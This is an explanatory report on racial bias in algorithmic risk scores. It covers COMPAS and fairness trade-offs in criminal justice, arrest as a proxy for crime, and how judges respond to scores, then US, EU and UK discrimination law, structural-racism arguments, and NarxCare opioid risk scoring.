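COMPAS tended to overestimate the risk of Black defendants who did not reoffend and underestimate the risk of white defendants who did. The article contrasted Brisha Borden, a Black woman rated high risk who had no new charges, with Vernon Prater, a white man rated low risk who was serving eight years for later breaking into a warehouse. ProPublica calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later conduct.

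Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Northpointe looked only at flagged defendants and found that similar shares of Black and white defendants had reoffended, as in the last row of the table. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also roughly calibrated, so that a given score meant about the same risk for both races. If anything, low scores slightly understated the risk for Black defendants, since 35% of Black defendants who were not flagged had a new arrest, compared with 29% of white defendants who were not flagged.

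ProPublica's data contained a mistake, but it did not cause the gap in error rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the way reporters had assembled the records inflated the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the share of flagged people who reoffended but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

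### Why both sides could be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the different error rates followed from the property Northpointe was defending. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that holds for any score with a cutoff:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who do not reoffend whom the score flags.
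- p is the base rate, the share of the whole group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people who reoffend whom the score misses.

Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In one group, p is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the score flags 65% of them, or 325. Those 325 make up 60% of everyone flagged, so the score must also flag about 217 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 43%.

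In the other group, p is 0.4. The score flags 260 of the 400 people who reoffend and about 173 of the 600 who do not, so its false positive rate is only 29%. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score misses the same share of people who reoffend. But people who do not reoffend are much more likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with more reoffending.

Developers can choose which measure to equalise, but each choice has a drawback. Chouldechova estimated that giving Black defendants in Broward the same false positive rate as white defendants, while keeping flags equally reliable, would mean failing to flag about 70% of Black defendants who reoffended. If a court instead set a higher cutoff for Black defendants, the error rates would be closer together, but flagged Black defendants would be more likely to reoffend than flagged white defendants, and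 the court would be applying a different standard to each race. Chouldechova thinks giving up equally reliable flags may be best in some cases.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result that does not depend on a cutoff. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in each group.
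- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have the same base rate or the score predicts perfectly. To see why, let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of people who do not. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

which can be rearranged as

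p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, then p must be the same too. The exception is a perfect score, for which x is 0 and y is 1, so the right-hand side is undefined. Nearly meeting all three conditions also requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. COMPAS had neither, and given two random defendants, it ranked their risk correctly only about 64% of the time. The proof also applies to a judge's own estimates of risk.

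These results do not show which measure a court should prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an uncalibrated score gives a judge a reason to interpret the same number differently depending on the defendant's race. But calibration does not help people who are wrongly flagged. If Broward had jailed every flagged defendant for 30 days and released everyone else, Black defendants with no later arrest would have spent an average of 13 days in jail, compared with 7 for white defendants with no later arrest.

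Chouldechova tested a more realistic version by applying two hypothetical sentencing rules, modelled on Pennsylvania's guidelines, to the Broward data. Black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants, both among those who reoffended and among those who did not. The only exception was the most serious category of charges, which had too few cases for a reliable comparison.

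### What rearrest measures

Both proofs take the base rate as given. In Broward, however, the base rate was the share of people who were arrested again, which is a proxy for the share who committed a new crime. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, that group will have a higher rearrest rate even if its members commit no more crime than others.

Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups use illegal drugs after release, but police arrest half of the users in group A and a quarter of those in group B. The rearrest rates are 20% and 10%, so an accurate forecast of rearrest will give group A an average score twice as high as group B's. The score is calibrated if, among people with a score of 20%, 20% in each group are rearrested. But 40% of the people with that score in group A use drugs, compared with 80% in group B. The same problem arose when hospitals used spending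 as a measure of illness.

This distortion is probably greatest for drug and traffic offences, which police often discover through patrols and stops. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) used a national survey of self-reported offences and arrests. Among respondents who admitted drug offences or driving under the influence, Black men were more likely than white men to have been arrested.

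Violent crime has a different pattern. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. The table shows how often these incidents led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
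| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 89% of recorded simple assault offenders were Black, and only 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, the figures were 57% and 54%. Within each place, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases of less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations with their data.

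A score trained on arrests for assault or robbery could therefore underestimate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants', while one trained on drug arrests could overestimate it. Predicting only violent rearrests, which some researchers consider the least biased option, avoids the problem with drug arrests but does not make arrest a reliable measure of crime. Because few rapes lead to arrest, such a score could also badly underestimate the risk of sexual offences by people of any race.

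Zilka and colleagues estimated how much this matters for four scores, using court records from Harris County, Texas. They compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age, first matching them on arrests. They then used national surveys to estimate how many crimes had not led to an arrest, assigned these crimes at random to people in the data, and matched people on total crimes instead. The table shows how much higher Black people scored than the matched white people, as a percentage of each score's range.

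| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, any new crime | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent crime | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Virginia pretrial score | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| British reconviction score (OGRS3) | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Matching people on arrests made the scores look almost even-handed because it hid differences in who gets arrested. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the surveys were national, arrest rates may differ in Harris County, and no data show which individuals committed the unrecorded crimes. The gap remained when the researchers varied their main assumptions.

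Policing could therefore account for some of the difference between Broward's base rates of 51% and 39%, but the arrest records cannot show how much. If the true rates of reoffending were equal, the mathematical conflict between calibration and equal error rates would disappear. But a score trained on arrests could still be biased against the group that police arrested more often.

### Whether scores help or harm compared with judges alone

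Judges also make biased predictions, so a score with a racial gap could still be an improvement. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) cites a 2018 simulation of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and other researchers. It suggested that letting an algorithm decide whom to detain could reduce crime by up to 24% without jailing more people, and could also narrow racial disparities. But the simulation replaced judges' decisions with the algorithm's, whereas real courts usually give judges a score and let them decide.

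Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia's introduction of risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. The scores were supposed to keep low-risk people convicted of non-violent crimes out of jail and prison. Judges responded to the scores. Defendants who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received sentences about 23% shorter than those who narrowly missed the cutoff. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. Overall incarceration for non-violent crimes did not change, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

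One reason was that the score rated young people as riskier, because they are more likely to reoffend, while judges often consider youth a reason for leniency. Judges may therefore have been pursuing a different goal, and not simply making worse predictions than the algorithm. Simulations in the version of the study published in 2024 suggested that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

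The 2019 version found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities across Virginia, although it could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. The gap in sentences widened in the courts where the scores seemed to influence judges most. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with the same high scores, which a calibrated score cannot prevent.

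Randomised trials give better evidence of how scores affect judges' decisions. The Access to Justice Lab, which evaluated the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, says the county considered using it partly because of concerns about racial disparities. Between 2017 and 2019, a trial there randomised whether the judge saw each defendant's score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that seeing the score barely changed judges' decisions overall. It made them more lenient towards women but hardly changed how they treated men.

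A similar trial in four Utah counties found a larger change. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests, 55% of which were of people who were not white. Judges decided from written files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. Their decisions were generally harsher than the PSA's recommendations. Without the score, judges required cash bail in 52.7% of all cases when the PSA would have recommended release without it. With the score, this fell to 46.1%. These figures combine all defendants, so they show a shift towards release but not whether racial disparities changed.

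The Utah trial also illustrates a general limit of risk scores. Suppose two defendants have the same high risk of rearrest if released without bail. Cash bail might prevent one from committing a crime but make no difference to the other. They would still get the same score, because a risk score predicts what will happen without bail, not how bail would change it. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that compare the likely results of each decision and include the harm of detaining someone unnecessarily. They have not built such a score for courts to use.

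Any effect on judges may also be temporary. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied Travis County, Texas, which introduced a risk assessment policy overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect disappeared within two months. How a court presents the information also affects decisions. Albright studied Kentucky, where judges already had risk predictions when the state introduced recommendations based on them, and found that the recommendations themselves affected bail decisions.

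New York City's assessment predicts whether people will return to court, so it avoids the problem of using rearrest as a label. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023 and found that the tool recommended release without conditions such as bail in 88% of them. But Shang's *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (2025) reports that judges did not reliably follow the tool's recommendations, and that how far they departed from them varied by race.

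Reforms that rely on judges' discretion can also help Black defendants less than white defendants. Shang describes a study of Massachusetts, which in 2017 began requiring judges to consider what defendants could afford when setting bail. The percentage of people held before trial fell by 40% among white people and by 3.1% among Black people.

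## Intent and effect in discrimination law

The large racial disparity in the Massachusetts bail figures would not be enough to prove unconstitutional discrimination in a US court. American law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race, and disparate impact, where a rule does not mention race but burdens one racial group more than others without adequate justification. The Constitution forbids only disparate treatment. Federal rules for hospitals and police also used to forbid disparate impact, but individuals could not sue to enforce them, and the government began repealing them in December 2025.

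### Purpose under the Constitution

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds government bodies, such as police forces and county hospitals, but not private companies. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, DC, challenged a verbal test that Black candidates failed about four times as often as white candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that a disproportionate impact alone does not violate the Constitution, and that a claimant also has to show a discriminatory purpose.

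*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) shows how demanding this requirement is. Georgia had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. His lawyers presented a study of more than 2,000 murder cases in the state. After adjusting for 39 non-racial factors, it found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black. The Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against McCleskey, five to four, because the study did not prove that anyone in his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. Discriminatory purpose means that the decision-maker chose a policy at least partly because it would harm a group, not merely despite knowing that it would.

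Purpose in this sense does not require hostility. The old kidney equation treated people differently by race, whatever its developers intended. An appointment scheduler that uses race to even out waiting times does the same. A public clinic using such a scheduler would probably face strict scrutiny, meaning it would have to show that its use of race was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A remedy that uses race can therefore be harder to defend legally than the disparity it was meant to remove.

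### Who can sue under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals and many police forces. The Supreme Court has interpreted the statute itself as a ban on intentional discrimination. For decades, however, federal agencies had regulations under Title VI that prohibited "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect.

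In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving licence test only in English. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the regulations on discriminatory effects were valid, but ruled that private individuals could not sue to enforce them. After that, someone harmed by a neutral rule could complain to a federal agency, but only the agency could enforce the regulations.

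An agency investigating such a complaint would generally ask whether a particular practice caused the disparity and whether the organisation could justify that practice. Even a justified practice could break the rules if an alternative would serve the same purpose with less disparity.

### The two rules applied to a health score and a patrol forecast

Suppose a county hospital assigns nurses using a score trained on spending, and a Black patient does not get a nurse while an equally ill white patient does. To win under the Constitution or in a private Title VI suit, she would have to show that the hospital chose the score because it ranked Black patients lower. The hospital could answer that it wanted to save money and that insurers already had complete spending records. If the hospital had read the 2019 study of the score and done nothing, she could use that as evidence of purpose. But a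 court could still conclude that the hospital had kept the score in spite of the harm rather than because of it.

Her case would be much stronger under a rule about effects. She could point to the gap in illness at equal scores and offer the repaired label as an alternative with less disparity. But she would have to persuade the agency to compare equally ill patients, because the simple selection rates seemed to favour Black patients.

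A resident challenging a patrol forecast would have a harder time under either test. PredPol's formula does not use race, and a police department could say that it adopted the software to prevent burglaries. The Los Angeles trial would help the department, because the racial make-up of arrests was about the same whether the software or human analysts drew the maps. Someone arrested in a target box would also have the same problem as McCleskey, because the map would not show why a particular officer stopped him.

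Under a rule about effects, the resident could propose an alternative, such as discarding some records of crimes that officers discover themselves. The health researchers could compare the score with laboratory results, but nobody has a complete count of crime to compare with the forecast. An agency would therefore struggle to tell whether the forecast sent too many officers to a Black neighbourhood or responded to more crime there.

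Some claims avoid the problem because they do not depend on race. One example is the Kentucky lawsuit over an arrest based on an uncorroborated face recognition match.

### The repeal of the rules on effects

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed the attorney general to begin repealing or amending every agency's Title VI regulations.

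The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its rules on discriminatory effects on 10 December, and announced that it would no longer pursue such cases against organisations it funds, which include many police forces. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Education made the same change in July, as HHS announced and ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In the two examples above, the agencies can therefore no longer act on effects alone under Title VI.

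The main legal argument for repeal is that regulations should not forbid what the statute allows. The Department of Justice relies on Sandoval, in which the Court said the regulations were in "considerable tension" with its earlier decisions. It also cites a 2024 ruling that a statute has a single best meaning, which an agency cannot extend. The department further argues that rules on effects encourage the discrimination they are meant to prevent. An organisation may not know about a disparity until it investigates, so the threat of liability pushes it to check its results by race and then treat racial groups differently to adjust them. Paula Stannard, who directs the civil rights office at HHS, said in the HHS announcement that HHS would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

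Opponents argue that intent is the wrong test for public programmes. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* says lawmakers understood that racially neutral choices in running these programmes could cause serious harm, and wanted a test that would keep the programmes inclusive. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* says the old rules let communities challenge barriers that look neutral on paper, including those that reduce access to care.

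The objection about sorting people by race applies more strongly to the appointment scheduler, which used race directly, than to the health score. Researchers had to compare the health score's results by race to find the problem, but the fix did not treat any patient differently because of race.

The way the agencies made these changes is also controversial. In *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, the law firm Pillsbury points out that the Justice Department did not invite public comment first. The firm also sees a tension between the rescission and guidance from July 2025, in which Attorney General Pam Bondi recommended that organisations with federal funding evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

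HHS will still consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence when it investigates intentional discrimination. But LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* concludes that people with claims based only on effects now have effectively no recourse under Title VI. The association, which represents non-profit services for older people, notes that the Fair Housing Act and some other statutes still recognise disparate impact. Employment law also allows such claims, which the Supreme Court accepted in 1971 and Congress wrote into law in 1991, according to CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard.

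States can also act under their own laws, as New York's regulators did when they challenged UnitedHealth's score. In August 2022, California's attorney general asked hospital chief executives how they were identifying and addressing racial disparities in commercial decision tools, according to *Race in the Machine*.

### The federal rule on patient care decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024, HHS published a rule under that section that specifically covers "patient care decision support tools". The rule, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), defines these as any automated or non-automated tool, method or technology that an organisation uses to support clinical decisions. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions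 to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that even a paper flowchart for triage counts.

The rule has three parts:

- Hospitals and other covered organisations must not discriminate through their use of these tools. This has applied since 5 July 2024.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. This is a continuing duty, and they had to comply by 1 May 2025.
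- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use. The deadline was the same.

The duty to identify tools clearly covers the old kidney equation, which had a term for race. An X-ray model that receives only an image has no such input, even if it can detect the patient's race, so only the general ban would apply. The cost-based score did not use race either, but it did use age and sex. A hospital would therefore have to identify it, and the duty to reduce the risk of discrimination would cover race as well as age and sex.

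A hospital does not have to stop using a tool just because it includes race. The Connecticut General Assembly's *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* says the provision is not intended to hinder the use of such tools. The regulation does not define "reasonable efforts", so a hospital might comply by replacing a formula, or perhaps by training doctors to interpret its results. If HHS finds discrimination, it can require a remedy for people who would have been in a programme if not for the discrimination, such as patients left out because of a biased score. It can also begin the process of cutting off federal funds.

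The rule on tools seems to remain in force as of December 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against racial discrimination. The section on tools was still in the code in mid-July, and LeadingAge reports that the repeal later that month was limited to Title VI.

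It is less clear whether a hospital breaks the rule if a tool unintentionally harms Black patients. Section 1557 prohibits discrimination on the grounds Title VI covers and uses Title VI's enforcement mechanisms. One possible reading is that, like Title VI, it prohibits only intentional discrimination. Milbank Memorial Fund describes section 1557 as one of several later laws that adopted a disparate-impact model. The Supreme Court had not settled the question when CHLPI reviewed the issue in May 2025.

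Hospitals may also find it harder to learn what is in the tools they buy. Federal certification of health software has required developers to provide a "model card" with information about AI tools. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* describes a December 2025 proposal to drop that requirement, and advises health systems to consider strengthening their own oversight of AI. The final version of the wider rule, released on 26 October 2026, cut 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven others (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*).

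### European and British law

The European Union bans some crime predictions, so a claimant does not have to prove intent or a racial disparity. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

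The word "solely" greatly limits the ban. Chicago's list would probably have been illegal in the EU if police had acted on the scores alone, but perhaps not if officers had added their own substantial assessment. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's, because they do not assess individuals. The act treats some other tools for predicting reoffending as high-risk, so they are legal but must meet strict requirements.

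An EU directive from 2000 forbids indirect racial discrimination, including in health care, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Individuals can bring these claims without proving intent, which Americans cannot do under Title VI. However, proving a disparity may be harder than in the United States because some European countries collect little or no data on race.

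In Britain, public bodies must consider the need to eliminate discrimination even before anyone proves it has happened. This public sector equality duty was central to *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the force's use of live face recognition after it deployed cameras near him once while he was shopping and again at a protest.

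The Court of Appeal ruled that the force had never tried to verify, directly or through independent tests, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court said this did not relieve the police of their own duty. Having an officer check each match was not enough either, since people also make mistakes when identifying faces. The court also found that the force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras.

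Ed Bridges won although there was no clear evidence that the software was biased, while McCleskey lost despite strong statistical evidence of a racial disparity. The British duty is mainly procedural, though. A police force could test its software, find a racial gap, consider it properly and still decide to use the software. Someone harmed by that decision could claim indirect discrimination, but the force could try to justify its decision.

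### Telling patients about medical AI

People can't challenge a tool if they don't know it was used. In *Race in the Machine*, the American law professor Khiara Bridges argues that doctors should have to tell patients when an algorithm has informed a recommendation, and explain how racial disparities in health may have affected its accuracy. They would do this during informed consent, when a doctor explains a proposed treatment and the patient decides whether to accept it.

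She starts from the premise that medical AI will probably reproduce racial inequality, because developers build and train it in a country with large racial disparities in health. She writes that informed consent originated in the Nuremberg trials' condemnation of Nazi medicine, and so began as a protest against racist medical abuse. She thinks that keeping patients of colour unaware of a tool that probably encodes racism would betray that history. She hopes that telling them will also encourage political pressure to change the conditions that make people ill.

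Many doctors, hospital executives and developers disagree. They told reporters that mentioning AI would distract patients and undermine their trust. Bridges answers that Black patients already have good reasons to distrust medicine, which makes disclosure more important. Some patients have also said they would not want to know, comparing disclosure to hearing statistics about how long they might live. Bridges acknowledges this but cites a nationally representative survey in which patients did want to know when AI was involved in their care.

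Another objection is that disclosure doesn't change the tool and leaves the patient to deal with it. Bridges presents informed consent as one of many efforts needed to eliminate bias and discusses the dangers of reforming it in isolation. A patient who learns that a score may be less accurate for Black people still can't tell whether her own score is wrong, although she could ask for another test or a second opinion.

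Her proposal also covers recommendations not to treat someone, but these are harder to disclose when they are made outside a consultation. The cost-based score ranked patients automatically, and patients ranked too low might never have had an appointment where a doctor could tell them about the score.

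## The argument that these harms are structural

American discrimination law focuses mostly on whether someone meant to treat Black people worse. Several scholars think this focus misses how automated systems do harm. They argue that the systems learn from the records of unequal institutions and reproduce their inequality, so the harm does not depend on anyone's intent, and fixing any single system will not end it. There is good evidence for parts of this argument, but weaker evidence on how common the harm is and whether it always falls on Black people.

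### Individual, institutional and structural racism

Individual racism is one person's prejudiced belief or conduct, such as a clerk's habit of understating what Black patients need. Institutional racism lies in an organisation's rules or routines, such as a clinic's practice of comparing every Black patient's breathing with a lower norm. The activist Stokely Carmichael and the political scientist Charles Hamilton popularised this distinction in *Black Power* (1967). Structural racism is disadvantage that several institutions, laws and sets of records produce together, whether or not anyone intends it. Many writers use "institutional" and "structural" interchangeably.

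Hospital finances illustrate the structural argument. *Hospitals That Serve Many Black Patients Have Lower Revenues and Profits* (Himmelstein, Ceasar and Himmelstein, 2022) compared the tenth of American hospitals with the highest share of Black patients with all the others. The first group received an average of $1,736 per day of patient care, while the others received $2,213. The gap was still $283 after the researchers adjusted for the complexity of patients' conditions and for hospital features such as size, region and teaching status. Closing the gap would have cost about $14 billion in 2018.

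Insurance explained about a third of the adjusted gap. Black Americans are more likely to be uninsured or on Medicaid, which usually pays hospitals less than private insurers do. Congress set up Medicaid separately from Medicare, the programme for older people, and left much of it to state governments, some of which were openly racist. Himmelstein and colleagues call the payment system structural racism because of its effects, and did not study the intentions of today's officials.

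If a developer trained a risk score on payments like these from hospitals across the country, patients at the lower-paid hospitals would appear to cost less and therefore to be healthier, even if they had received the same care as patients elsewhere.

### Benjamin, Roberts, Mayson and Achiume

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin gave the argument its best-known name, the "New Jim Code", in *Race After Technology* (2019). The name plays on the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South. It refers to technologies that reproduce existing inequalities but which people see as "more objective and progressive than the discriminatory systems of a previous era" (quoted in Oliva, *Dosing Discrimination*, 2022). Their apparent neutrality is part of the harm, because people are less likely to question a number than an openly racist rule. In a commentary on the cost-based health score, Benjamin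 argued that the lower spending on Black patients reflected how little the health system valued them.

The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts focuses more on how agencies work together. Her essay *Digitizing the Carceral State* (2019) describes a system of surveillance and punishment that extends beyond police and prisons to welfare offices and child protection. These agencies collect data on many of the same poor families, who are disproportionately Black. Their software then treats the effects of inequality as risks that the families pose, which the agencies use to justify watching them more closely.

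Sandra Mayson, a law professor, argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the problem is prediction itself. All predictions rely on the past, so in a racially unequal society they project past inequality into the future, whether a judge or an algorithm makes them. She rejects three popular remedies as superficial or even counterproductive: removing inputs that correlate with race, adjusting an algorithm to equalise its predictions, and returning to human judgement. She thinks courts should define more precisely which risks matter, and should not lock people up because of a risk that nobody can measure without racial distortion. Where possible, they should respond to high risk with support.

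E. Tendayi Achiume, then the United Nations' independent expert on racism, gives the broadest account in *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* (2020). She starts from the international convention against racial discrimination, which covers distinctions with a discriminatory "purpose or effect". She describes direct discrimination, which is motivated by prejudice, and indirect discrimination, which can result from a neutral rule. When the two combine so thoroughly that they limit a group's rights in many areas of life, she calls the result a racially discriminatory structure.

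One of her examples is the Gangs Violence Matrix, a British police database. Black people made up 78% of those listed, although police figures attributed 27% of serious youth violence to Black people. Police shared the list with job centres, housing associations and schools, so an officer's assumption about a teenager could also affect his education and his family's housing. These harms could accumulate even if none of these bodies was prejudiced.

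Achiume also explains why companies keep building such systems. Most of them aim to make a profit, not to discriminate, but in an economy with large racial inequalities, profitable products will typically reinforce those inequalities. She concludes that better engineering alone cannot fix the problem, and that affected communities should help make the decisions. In Amnesty International's *Joint civil society statement* (2020), a group of organisations welcomed her report and called for "structural intervention".

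### The argument in five steps

These writers differ in scope, but they share an argument:

1. Records carry the results of past racial inequality.
2. Systems that predict from those records reproduce the inequality, whether or not anyone intends it.
3. This happens in unrelated fields and in products from unrelated makers.
4. The people harmed have little power to contest the results.
5. Repairing one system at a time will therefore not end the harm.

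Developers cannot rebut this argument by proving they had good intentions, because none of its steps depends on intent. But each step is a factual claim, and some are better supported than others.

### How records affect predictions

There is strong evidence that records reflect past inequality. Hospital bills understated how ill Black patients were because these patients had received less care, and drug arrests in Oakland were concentrated in areas that police watched closely.

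But unequal records do not always make Black people look worse. Fogliato and colleagues found that robberies by Black offenders led to an arrest less often than robberies by white offenders. A score trained on those arrests could therefore understate Black defendants' relative risk. If the arrest gap exists because police do less for Black victims, the unequal policing that harms those victims would also lower Black defendants' scores. So it is not possible to predict which way a score will err just from knowing that an institution is unequal.

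The effect of an accurate forecast also depends on what people do with it. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 Black defendants and 200 of every 1,000 white defendants would miss a court date, mostly because they have no transport. A perfect forecast flags all of them. If the court jails everyone flagged, it jails Black defendants at twice the rate of white defendants. If it instead offers them lifts that prevent half of the missed hearings, missed hearings fall to 200 and 100 per 1,000, and the racial gap shrinks from 200 to 100. This supports Mayson's preference for helping people at high risk, and shows that a forecast that reflects inequality does not have to increase it.

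The argument that predictions repeat the patterns in past records explains cost-based scores, patrol forecasts and court scores much better than it explains some other harms in medicine and policing. The old kidney equation included race deliberately. Pulse oximeters misread dark skin because of how light passes through pigment. Several wrongful arrests would not have happened if detectives had checked an alibi. These cases may still have institutional causes, such as manufacturers testing oximeters on too few people with dark skin.

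### Opioid risk scores

Opioid risk scores are a useful test of the structural argument because they connect medicine with policing. American states run prescription drug monitoring programmes, databases that record the opioids, sedatives and other controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. Oliva, a law professor, writes that these databases were designed for law enforcement, and that agencies such as the Drug Enforcement Administration use them to look for doctors who overprescribe. Most states require doctors to check the database before they prescribe. A doctor who sees a high score may therefore worry about being investigated as well as about the patient's safety.

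The main product is NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use it. It shows doctors and pharmacists three scores that compare a patient's use of narcotics, sedatives and stimulants with that of other patients in the state's database. A fourth, the Overdose Risk Score, runs from 000 to 999 and comes from a logistic regression with ten inputs. A model of this kind has the form

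risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀x₁₀)))

where each x is an input, such as the number of doctors who have prescribed controlled drugs to the patient, and each b is the weight the model gives it.

Bamboo Health says that the score does not predict whether a patient will overdose. But the company trained the model to distinguish people who had died of an accidental overdose from people who had not (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*). The training data came from one Midwestern state and covered more than 5,000 people who had died this way and 500,000 who had not.

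Oliva argued in 2022 that NarxCare based its scores partly on how patients paid, how far they travelled, and their histories of crime and sexual trauma. She expected these inputs to raise the scores of Black patients, who are more likely to have a criminal record and to lack insurance. Bamboo Health replies that NarxCare has never contained criminal histories, medical claims or records of sexual assault, and that its analysis does not include race, insurance status or payment method.

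Both sides may be partly right. Oliva cited a 2017 company presentation as evidence that paying cash raised a patient's score, while the company's denial about payment is in the present tense. Her evidence that the score used criminal history is weaker. She cited marketing material that listed criminal cases among possible data sources, and a presentation showing that several states had added such records to their monitoring programmes, but neither shows that the score used them. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) explains that states can add their own warning indicators to the screen, but that these do not change the scores. The inputs that Wang and colleagues took from this document were doses and the numbers of prescribers and pharmacies.

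Even these inputs can be misleading. By default, NarxCare displays a warning if more than five clinicians have prescribed a patient controlled drugs in a year. A cancer patient who got such drugs from six specialists would trigger it, as might someone whose doctors kept retiring or refusing to treat her. Oliva cites a study in which 20% of the patients whom monitoring programmes were most likely to flag as "doctor shoppers" had cancer.

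Oliva wrote that NarxCare scores "likely" disadvantage Black patients but did not measure whether they do. No published study seems to compare individual patients' scores by race. The closest evidence is mixed and comes from averages for California neighbourhoods, which cannot show which residents had high scores. *Examining Bias in the Narxcare Score*, by Wang, Snell and colleagues, found in 2024 that having at least three prescribers was more common in poorer areas and in areas with more white, Native American, Pacific Islander or Hispanic residents. *Measurement Bias in Machine Learning-Enhanced Opioid Risk Scoring Systems* used similar data and concluded that common inputs might disadvantage both Black and white patients, as well as women, older people and several other groups.

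Past discrimination could raise or lower a Black patient's score. Doctors often undertreat Black patients' pain. Oliva cites a study of children with appendicitis in which 12.2% of Black children and 33.9% of white children received opioids. Because the score counts doses, undertreatment would tend to lower it. But a patient who has to try several doctors to get her pain treated could accumulate more prescribers, which would raise it. Only data on real scores could show which effect is larger.

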